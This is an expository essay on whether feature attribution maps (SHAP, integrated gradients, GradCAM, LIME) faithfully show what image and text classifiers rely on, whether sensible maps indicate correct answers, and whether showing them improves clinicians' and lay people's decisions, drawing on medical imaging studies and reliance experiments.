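Bilodeau and colleagues prove that models like these always exist, for any two kinds of behaviour that the user wants to tell apart. Suppose she uses the attribution to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Let the specificity be the probability that she correctly recognises a rising model, and the sensitivity the probability that she correctly recognises a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, whatever rule she uses,

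$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than a coin.

The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could predict which way the output moved and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the three image datasets.

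The image results may be weaker evidence against feature attributions than they seem, because the researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature, and a small change in one pixel hardly matters to a network or a doctor. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but an experiment with whole lesions would be closer to what the specialist needs.

She may also want to know whether the network would have given the same grade without the lesion, which involves a large change, from the lesion to healthy tissue. For a model with one feature, a complete attribution gives exactly the effect of moving that feature to the baseline. In all three models in the table, replacing 1 with 0 lowers the output by 1. This no longer holds with several features, as the credits of 3 for $x_1 x_2$ show. Integrated gradients still correctly divide up the change from the baseline, but the theorem shows that people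 often use them to answer a question about small changes that they don't answer. In one study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, the researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the results.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. To see whether an output depends on a feature, one can try random values of the feature within a chosen range and check whether the output changes.

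The number of runs this takes depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose it can't change faster than a rate $L$, and the user cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of length $\delta$. The narrowest bump that reaches a height of $\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon / L$ wide, so one random value lands on it with probability $2\varepsilon / (L\delta)$. The chance of finding it in $n$ attempts is

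$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each attempt has a 40% chance of finding the bump, and five attempts find it about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a dependence on ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 runs.

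That is a worst-case figure, and a well-chosen experiment can need far fewer runs. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on two X-rays, they learned more about those two predictions than they could have from any heatmap. But they thought to test the markers because heatmaps had drawn their attention to them. An attribution can help suggest what to change in an experiment, even if it isn't reliable enough to establish what the model relied on.

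### Testing one network and one method

Researchers were still using the scrambling test in 2025. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image network, HiT, changed a lot when the researchers randomised the network's weights. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random noise would also have passed the test.

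Recent studies of language models, including those by Walker and Ewetz and by Tan and colleagues, have tested attributions by removing the text that received the most credit. These tests are more informative because they change the text that the attribution marks as important. Nguyen found that completeness can fail in practice, which suggests a quick check for any single prediction: add up the attributions and compare the total with the change they should explain. A large gap is a warning, but a small one doesn't show that the credit went to the right features.

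For the retina network, developers could take several hundred photographs, paint healthy-looking tissue over the most highlighted spot in each, and record how much the score for the grade falls. They would then repeat this with spots chosen by an edge detector and spots chosen at random. If painting over the highlighted spots has no more effect than painting over the edge detector's choices, the map is no better than an edge detector at finding what the network relied on. Developers should also train one copy of the network on photographs in which a stamp predicts the disease and another on photographs in which it doesn't. A faithful map would highlight the stamp strongly only for the network that uses it.

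The result would apply only to this network, this attribution method and photographs like these, and the developers would have to repeat the test after retraining. It would also be an average, so the map for a particular patient could still be wrong. When a grade seems doubtful, the specialist can have the software paint over the highlighted lesion in that photograph and rerun the network. This takes a moment and shows directly whether the grade depended on the lesion.

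## Does relying on sensible features make the answer right?

Suppose the software paints over the highlighted lesion and the network changes its grade. The specialist now has good evidence that the grade depended on the lesion, and she agrees that lesions are the right thing to look at, but the grade could still be wrong. If she takes the map as a reason to accept the grade, she is assuming that predictions based on sensible features are right more often than other predictions. Researchers can test this assumption by counting how often each kind of prediction is right.

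### Four cases

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, sort predictions by whether the answer is right and whether the highlighted features are reasonable. Their networks classify photographs as showing a man or a woman. A person counts the highlighted features as reasonable only if they would be enough on their own to classify the picture and include no object that merely tends to appear with one gender, such as kitchenware.

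Three of the examples in this table come from Gao and colleagues. The other comes from *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, which presents a network for identifying an artery with an abnormal course.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible features | The map highlights the abnormal artery, and the network reports one | The map highlights a man's beard, but the network gets his gender wrong |
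| Odd features | The map highlights a bicycle, and the network correctly classifies the man with it | The map highlights a horse, and the network gets the person's gender wrong |

The knee network also produced a false alarm for a sensible reason. Its map highlighted an area at the back of the knee, where the network had probably mistaken a normal vessel for an abnormal one. A radiologist would expect the network to look at vessels, so she could not have spotted the error from the map alone. The network's probability was more informative in this pair of scans, at 100% for the correct answer and 68% for the false alarm.

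*Automated artifact detection in abbreviated dynamic contrast-enhanced (DCE) MRI-derived maximum intensity projections* reports a similar result for a network that detects artefacts, or flaws in the image, in breast scans. The highlighted areas looked blurred in some of the network's false alarms, and blur is a natural thing to look for in this task.

Networks do sometimes rely on odd features when they make mistakes. *Ulcerative Colitis, LAIR1 and TOX2 Expression, and Colorectal Cancer Deep Learning* describes a network that classifies images of bowel tissue. When the researchers reviewed its few mistakes, they attributed most of them either to images that couldn't support a diagnosis or to the network focusing on the wrong region. But they were looking for reasons for answers they already knew were wrong. To know whether a map that highlights the wrong region suggests a mistake, they would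 also have to count how many correct answers have such a map.

### A guitar with the wrong label

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a picture of an acoustic guitar that Inception, a Google image network, had labelled "electric guitar". The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME attributed the wrong label to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even when the label is wrong, because it shows that the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably.

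That is a fair judgement of the classifier, but it shouldn't reassure someone who has to accept or reject this label. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the highlighted part is weak evidence for one label over the other. The label's low probability, with another label close behind, is a much better warning than the map.

Rudin gives a more extreme example, in which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same. She points out that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell a user how the network uses it. She also objects to researchers showing only the map for the correct label, since the maps for the other labels might look just as convincing. Users can check for this by comparing the map for the predicted label with the map for the runner-up.

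An attribution also doesn't show how the network combined the features. Suppose two spots in a retinal image are features with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. One network multiplies the two values, and another averages them. Both networks output 1, and integrated gradients gives each spot a credit of 0.5 in both. The specialist notices that one of the spots is dust on the lens. Without it, the first network's output would fall to 0 and the second's only to 0.5, so the specialist can't tell from the attributions how much the dust changed the grade.

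Evidence that the network ignored is even harder to notice, because it gets no credit and so no colour on the map. If the network overlooked some bleeding at the edge of the retina, the specialist will find out only by examining the whole photograph herself. The display can also hide evidence against a label. In the guitar example, LIME's pictures showed only the patches that favoured each label and greyed out the rest.

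### Treating the attribution as evidence

A map can be useful despite all these omissions if right answers have sensible maps more often than wrong answers do. Let $p$ be the network's accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers whose maps look sensible to a particular reader, and $t$ the share of wrong answers whose maps do. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer with a sensible map is right:

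$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{sensible}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,t}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. The network is right 90% of the time, and the reader finds the map sensible for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map looks sensible | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Map looks odd | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The reader should be 90% confident that the answer is right before looking at the map. A sensible map raises that to 92%, and an odd one lowers it to 82%. If she rejects every answer with an odd map, she discards 180 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. Her verdict on the map, used as a two-valued confidence score, has an AUROC of 0.60.

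Even if a reader found the maps of all 100 wrong answers odd, 180 of the 280 odd maps would still belong to right answers. When a network is 90% accurate, an odd map can make an answer more likely wrong than right only if fewer than one in nine right answers have odd maps. Readers therefore need to be very good at recognising the maps of right answers, including the unusual ones.

The same reader learns more from the map when the network is worse. If the network is right only half the time, its answers are right 57% of the time when the map looks sensible and 33% of the time when the map looks odd. An odd map is then a good reason to reject the answer, although a sensible map is still a poor reason to accept it. This may partly explain why attributions look so useful in demonstrations, where researchers often use a network they deliberately made bad.

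The hospital could also have doubtful answers checked instead of rejecting them. In the first example, a second specialist who checked the 220 cases with odd maps would find 40 mistakes, compared with about 22 in 220 cases chosen at random. But the 220 cases with the lowest softmax confidence might also contain 40 mistakes.

### How often wrong answers look sensible

Most researchers who study this compare the map with an area that an expert has marked as relevant, rather than asking a reader for her verdict. *Shared Interest* (2021) uses three measures. Suppose an expert marks 100 pixels, the map highlights 50, and 40 are in both. The map covers 40% of the pixels the expert marked, and 80% of the pixels it highlights are in her area. The third measure, intersection over union, divides the 40 shared pixels by the 110 that are marked, highlighted or both, which gives 36%. The map looks precise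 by one measure but incomplete by another, so researchers have to decide which kind of agreement counts as sensible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that none of these measures shows whether the map is faithful.

On chest X-rays, GradCAM's maps match experts' markings more closely when the network is more confident. Confident answers are usually right more often, so a well-placed map seems encouraging, but it may give the user no information beyond the confidence score.

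Another invented example shows how this could happen. A network makes 800 confident predictions, of which 760 are right, and 200 unsure ones, of which 140 are right. The map looks sensible for 90% of the confident predictions and 50% of the unsure ones, and within each group the rate is the same for right and wrong answers. Across both groups combined, the map looks sensible for 84% of right answers and 66% of wrong ones. Those rates resemble the ones in the earlier example, but the map is useless to anyone who can see the confidence score. Researchers therefore have to compare right and wrong answers that have similar confidence.

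A result from October 2026 suggests that an odd map can be a very weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* tested two networks that classify brain tumours. Both recognised more than 94% of pituitary tumours, but the highest point of the GradCAM map was inside the marked tumour less than 13% of the time. If both figures cover the same scans, then out of every 100 scans, at least 87 had the highest point outside the tumour and at most 6 had the wrong label. Even if all the wrong labels were among those 87 scans, about 93% of the 87 were labelled correctly. A user who rejected answers because the map pointed outside the tumour would have rejected right answers nearly every time. This may be partly because GradCAM maps are coarse and do worst on small targets.

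Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) addressed this question more directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*. They trained a network to distinguish low-grade from high-grade gliomas, which are brain tumours, using four kinds of MRI scan for each patient. It was right about 88% of the time. Six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own clinical judgement. One goal was to find out whether these ratings indicate the quality of the network's decision, and Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 attribution methods they examined met this requirement. However, six surgeons is a small group, and a network with that accuracy doesn't provide many mistakes to rate.

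The surgeons also had a stricter idea of a sensible map than an expert's outline can capture. One spent 90% of the time on a single kind of scan, so a map that found the tumour in another kind did not get full marks. Jin and colleagues therefore weight each kind of scan by how much it contributes to the network's accuracy. If the weights for two kinds of scan are 0.9 and 0.1, and the share of the highlighting that lies inside the tumour is 20% in the first and 80% in the second, the score is

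$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

A plain average would have been 0.5. Jin and colleagues reviewed 102 works on explaining medical image networks, and only 8% evaluated the explanations in a study with physicians.

In some settings the two rates seem almost equal. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) discusses three studies in which maps failed to help people deal with wrong predictions, presumably because the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong ones. It also cites a study in which maps helped people anticipate a network's mistakes more when someone had tampered with the picture than when the network had misclassified an unaltered one. That fits the knee scan and the guitar, where nobody had tampered with the picture and the map looked fine.

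There are exceptions. *Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023) studies networks that count the objects in a picture. When a conventionally trained network was wrong, its map often highlighted a "bridge" across the space between objects, and joining objects this way could plausibly lead to a wrong count. A network trained with a different objective showed other signs, such as broken outlines or highlighting inside the objects. The evidence is example pictures, with no count of how many right answers also had bridges. Still, a user who had learned these signs might well catch some mistakes, though she would have to learn new signs whenever the developers changed the training.

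### Better maps without better answers

If relying on sensible features produces right answers, training a network to use the areas that experts consider relevant should make it more accurate. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues expected to find this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They built two sets of chest X-rays, each with a shortcut that was present in the training images and reversed in the test images. In one set, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one of two hospital collections. In the other, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

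"Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization" tests several ways of making a network ignore everything outside a marked area. ActDiff, one of the methods it introduces, penalises the network during training if shuffling the pixels outside that area changes its internal representation of the image. The table gives the overlap between integrated gradients and the marked area (intersection over union), and the AUROC for separating sick from healthy patients.

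| Condition | Training | Overlap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Enlarged heart | ActDiff, with the shortcut | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary, without the shortcut | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Pneumonia | Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Pneumonia | ActDiff, with the shortcut | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Pneumonia | Ordinary, without the shortcut | 0.10 | 0.76 |

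For enlarged hearts, ActDiff made the maps look much better and the diagnoses only slightly better. The ordinary network trained without the shortcut had less sensible maps than ActDiff's, but it was far more accurate. For pneumonia, ActDiff turned a network that was much worse than chance into a fairly useful one, even though the overlap fell. Someone choosing between the two pneumonia networks by their maps would have picked the worse one.

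The two measures did rise together in a set of artificial pictures, where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in a bottom corner. Attributions are well suited to such a shortcut because it has a fixed place outside the marked area. Real X-rays can also have shortcuts inside the marked area. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only medical pictures, with small samples and large differences between training and test data. They also compared whole networks, and the link could be stronger when comparing a single network's right and wrong answers. Gao and colleagues found, more positively, that correcting unreasonable maps made their gender classifier more accurate when training pictures were scarce.

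### Odd features that are real signals

An expert's marking records what experts know, but a network can learn things they don't. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists can't do by looking. These photographs evidently contain information that doctors haven't been taught to read, and some of it may concern disease. Networks might also have used information from outside the pituitary tumours, since a growing tumour can push on the tissue around it. But *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* does not claim that they did, and its results can't settle the question.

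If the specialist accepts only grades that rest on features she recognises, the network can help her find a lesion she overlooked, but she can never learn a new sign of disease from it. But she can't accept odd features as possible discoveries without also accepting grades that rest on the clinic's stamp, because the two can look equally odd on an attribution map.

Data from several clinics can help distinguish a real sign of disease from a pattern specific to one clinic. Suppose the map often highlights a patch of retina where the specialist sees no sign of disease. The developers collect the predictions that rely on this patch and check how often they are right for each clinic and type of camera. If accuracy is about 90% everywhere, the patch probably contains a real sign of disease, even if no one can name it. If it is 90% at one clinic and 50% at the others, the network has probably learned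 something about that clinic.

Even a real pattern may be unsuitable for the decision at hand. Pneumonia patients with asthma did have a lower risk of death, though this would have looked very odd to a doctor. She would have been right to object to sending those patients home, because she knew why the pattern existed. She could not have judged whether to trust the pattern just from how odd it looked.

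### Measuring the rates for one use

For the retina network, the hospital would need photographs from its own patients, the network's grades and maps, and a reliable way to establish the right grades. It would then have to measure how often the maps look sensible when the grade is right and when it is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tests explanations of chest X-ray classifications, usefully assesses predictions and explanations separately. Three expert radiologists judged whether the system's advice was correct and rated the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. The paper notes that an explanation can contain a lot of incorrect information even when the prediction is right, and vice versa.

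The hospital should give the two jobs to different specialists. A person who knows that a grade is wrong will look for faults in its map, which would make maps seem better at revealing mistakes than they are. A scale from 1 to 7 is also more useful than a choice between "sensible" and "odd", because the hospital can work out how accurate the grades are at each rating. It might find that only the lowest rating is a serious warning.

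The number of wrong grades limits how precise the result can be. If the network is 90% accurate, it will grade about 100 of 1,000 photographs wrongly. If 60 of those have sensible maps, the true share of wrong grades with sensible maps could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. With 100 photographs, there would be only about ten wrong grades, too few for the hospital to estimate that share usefully.

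It should then choose how many cases its specialists have time to check, perhaps 200 in 1,000, and pick them three ways: by lowest confidence, by lowest map rating, and by a combination of the two fitted on other photographs. The learned calibrator for question answering passed a test of this kind without anyone looking at a map. If the combination finds 60 mistakes and confidence alone finds 58, the specialists' time would be better spent examining the photographs than rating the maps.

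## Do people make better decisions when shown attributions?

Even if sensible maps usually came with correct grades, the specialist could still misinterpret them. She might miss a real problem that a map shows, or trust a convincing map over her own reading of the photograph. To find out whether maps improve decisions, researchers have to show some people a prediction with a map, show others the same prediction without one, and compare how often each group decides correctly.

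### What to count

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls it overreliance when a person accepts a wrong prediction and underreliance when they reject a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. An experiment has to report both, because an aid can reduce one while increasing the other.

Let $p$ be the network's accuracy, $a$ the share of its right predictions that people accept, and $r$ the share of its wrong predictions that they reject. If people can only accept or reject, the share of correct decisions is

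$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose an attribution map makes people more willing to accept any prediction, so that the share of correct predictions they accept, $a$, rises by 0.05 and the share of wrong predictions they reject, $r$, falls by 0.05. If the network is right 90% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises by $0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points, even though people are no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. If the network is right half the time, the same changes produce no gain.

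In some early studies, explanations probably improved people's decisions by leading them to follow the software more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated recent studies in which explanations had helped people, and found that the software alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people recognised fake reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the software was right 87.0% of the time. When software is that much more accurate than people, they will improve by following it more often, even if they do so blindly.

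Some studies leave out wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, as it acknowledges, so an aid that made doctors agree with everything would have scored perfectly. Surveys of trust have a similar weakness, because they can't show whether clinicians would catch mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one such survey, in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM highly for understandability and trust.

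A specialist who accepts a grade with a well-calibrated confidence of 95% may have decided sensibly even if the grade turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance. Experiments mostly measure outcomes, which is reasonable if they average over many decisions.

Studies should also test whether people decide better with a map than with just the prediction and its confidence score, because improving on no help at all is too low a standard.

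### Everyday objects, dogs and birds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) made this comparison with 320 lay people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and others dog breeds. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the predicted label and three examples of it.

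One group got no further help. Two groups also saw attribution maps: one group saw maps from GradCAM, and the other saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the picture that best supports the label. A fourth group saw maps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the network being explained. The last group saw three training pictures, chosen from those with the predicted label because they most resembled the photograph. The table shows how often people accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones on unaltered photographs.

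| Help in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels rejected | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
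| Similar training pictures | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

With both attribution methods, people accepted more correct labels but rejected fewer wrong ones, as we would expect if the maps mainly make people more likely to agree with the model. The changes were small for ImageNet, but for dogs, the share of wrong labels that people rejected fell by 9 percentage points with Extremal Perturbation. Similar training images were the only aid that helped people both accept more correct labels and reject more wrong ones on ImageNet. For dogs, these images, like the maps, led people to accept more wrong labels, perhaps because the wrong breed often looks almost the same as the right one.

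Half of these labels were wrong, and the researchers had deliberately included many wrong labels with high confidence and right labels with low confidence. They also estimated that, on the usual mix of ImageNet photographs, people with only the confidence score would decide correctly 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 4 points more often. This is the study's best result for attributions. Automatically accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be correct 80.8% of the time. However, maps of the conspicuous object also gave an advantage of about 2 points over the confidence score, so roughly half of the gain required no information about the network. With GradCAM, much of the gain came from right labels with high confidence, which people accepted 98% of the time instead of 92%. They rejected wrong labels with low confidence about as often as they did without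 it.

On the dog images, people did worse than a fixed confidence rule, whether or not they saw heatmaps. Only the group shown similar training pictures beat the rule, by 82.9% to 81.1%. Most participants presumably didn't know enough about dog breeds to correct the network.

Nguyen and colleagues also dropped integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Their results therefore don't directly cover the retina specialist's map, though their reason for dropping the method isn't encouraging.

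*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how much people can learn from the explanation itself. Its 19 small studies had 950 participants in total and hid the names of the predicted labels so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With GradCAM explanations of bird species predictions, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

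If a network is right 90% of the time, these two rates imply, by Bayes' rule, that a prediction is about 91% likely to be right when the map convinces such a reader and 88% likely when it doesn't. The rates for GradCAM on ImageNet, 70.8% and 55.2%, give 92% and 85%. A reader who knew the birds, or at least the predicted label, might do better.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible labels of the same picture and had to choose the correct label. With GradCAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right about a bird, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which label the network had predicted in those wrong cases, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time. The maps evidently helped people somewhat in identifying the network's prediction, but gave them almost no help in recognizing when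 it was wrong.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which gives unreliable answers. This could affect ratings of how convincing an explanation is, but not the task of choosing between four labels, where each answer is either right or wrong.

HIVE's participants still liked explanations, even though the explanations rarely helped them find mistakes. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations for low-risk tasks, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

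### When people and the software are equally good

People have little chance of improving on a model that is much more accurate than they are, so Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the two were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people across three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The model was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

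Some people worked alone, some saw the software's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME or short passages chosen by a person. For the logic questions, a person wrote a brief argument for each possible answer. After each question, everyone learned whether they had answered correctly, and they earned more for correct answers.

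In all three tasks, people using the software did better than people or the software alone. For beer reviews, people who saw the software's answers and confidence scores were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. In the other two tasks, adding explanations to the confidence scores didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

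The totals combine opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer helped people when that answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. For book reviews, these explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the prediction was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the software's mistakes on book reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on the software less. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

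The researchers tried two improvements. The first was to explain the software's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the software less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly, because people who doubted an answer didn't necessarily know the right one. The second was to use human-written explanations for the reviews, which didn't help significantly either. Participants still appreciated the combination. For beer reviews, 70% of those who got it found the software's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

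### Doctors with good and bad models

Lay people might fail to use an attribution map because they lack the knowledge to judge what it highlights. Experiments with clinicians can test this. The most informative one, a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and other researchers, deliberately included a bad model. In it, 457 American hospital clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half saw only the model's predictions, and half also saw image-based explanations of them.

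Each clinician worked with an ordinary model in some cases and with a systematically biased one in others. Without a model, clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how much the models changed that accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the ordinary model helped them. Explanations reduced that harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the plausible range runs from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. The study therefore gives no evidence that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, but it doesn't rule out a useful amount of protection.

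This result is striking because the explanations showed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The students in the husky experiment noticed the snow in a similar situation, but someone had asked them how the classifier worked. A clinician making a diagnosis is thinking about the patient and may see a highlighted bone without considering what it implies about the model.

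The systematic review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was about seven more correct readings out of 875, and it was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, so the increase could have come from looking at the scan again.

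Heatmaps came closest to success in an experiment on the retina specialist's own task. Sayres and colleagues (2019) gave eye doctors a network's grades for diabetic retinopathy together with integrated gradients maps. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that doctors graded more accurately with this assistance than experts did unassisted or with the model's predictions alone. The doctors also became more confident, and they were slower at first but got faster with experience. However, accuracy fell for patients who didn't have the disease.

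The net effect on accuracy depends on how many of the patients have the disease. Suppose assistance raises accuracy by 5 percentage points for patients with the disease and lowers it by 2 points for those without it. If half of the patients have the disease, average accuracy rises by 1.5 points. In a screening programme where one patient in five has it, average accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

### Making it cheaper to check

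Vasconcelos and colleagues think people often accept wrong predictions because checking them takes too much effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, a sensible person may do neither. A simple version of the trade-off is that she checks a prediction when

$$(1-p)\,v > c$$

where $1-p$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong, $v$ is what she gains by catching a mistake, and $c$ is the effort of checking. An explanation that lowers $c$ should reduce overreliance.

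They tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't noticeably reduce overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance, and people were also more accurate overall. Following a coloured line through a maze that size takes much less time than solving it. Written directions to the same exit ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because tracing them through the maze was too tedious. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and people never accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people tried this version, with about three wrong suggestions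 each, so the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions may not be zero.

People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If a suggestion has a 20% chance of being wrong and checking always finds the right exit, a check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher reward and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. The same reasoning suggests that people are more likely to stop checking when a network is very accurate. If only one grade in 20 is wrong, examining any particular grade has little expected benefit unless a mistake would be very harmful.

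These experiments show that overreliance isn't inevitable. They provide less evidence about attributions, because a heatmap can't prove that a grade is right the way a path through a maze can prove that an exit is right. If the path goes from the entrance to the suggested exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right, no matter how the suggestion was computed.

Fok and Weld build their theory on this difference, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant. They compare this to a well-known class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour a large network of points with three colours so that no neighbours match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

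One paper lists 29 results from earlier studies and reports whether people and software together outperformed both people alone and software alone. They did in all five cases where the paper classifies the explanation as letting people verify the software's answer. They did not in 21 of the other 24 cases, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanations.

That pattern is almost too neat, because Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. They also count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, although Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had placed it among studies where people and software together did not beat the software alone. Requiring the pair to beat both the person and the software alone is also a demanding standard. A heatmap could help a specialist reject more wrong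 grades even if she and the network together remained less accurate than the network alone. Still, the theory fits most of the evidence and predicts where attributions should be useful.

### A heatmap and a highlighted passage

Suppose a chatbot highlights the sentence in a reference book that most influenced its answer about a drug's dose. If the sentence gives that dose and the user trusts the book, she can verify the answer without knowing whether the chatbot relied on the sentence. Fok and Weld give this kind of highlighted source as a rare case in which an extract can help people do better than they or the software would alone. Highlighting the words that led a model to classify a review as positive doesn't verify the classification, because a review can contain several cheerful words and still be negative overall.

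An explanation can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. A sentence that doesn't mention the dose leaves the question open, and a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path leads to the exit.

A retina map falls somewhere in between. If the network predicts disease and the map highlights a tiny haemorrhage that the specialist had missed, she can zoom in and confirm it. But no single spot can confirm a prediction that the retina is healthy, so she still has to search the whole photograph. A severity grade is also hard to confirm from one highlighted lesion, because it depends on what else is in the eye. Maps should therefore help more with patients who have the disease than with those who don't. The result for the retinal photographs fits this explanation but doesn't show that it is correct.

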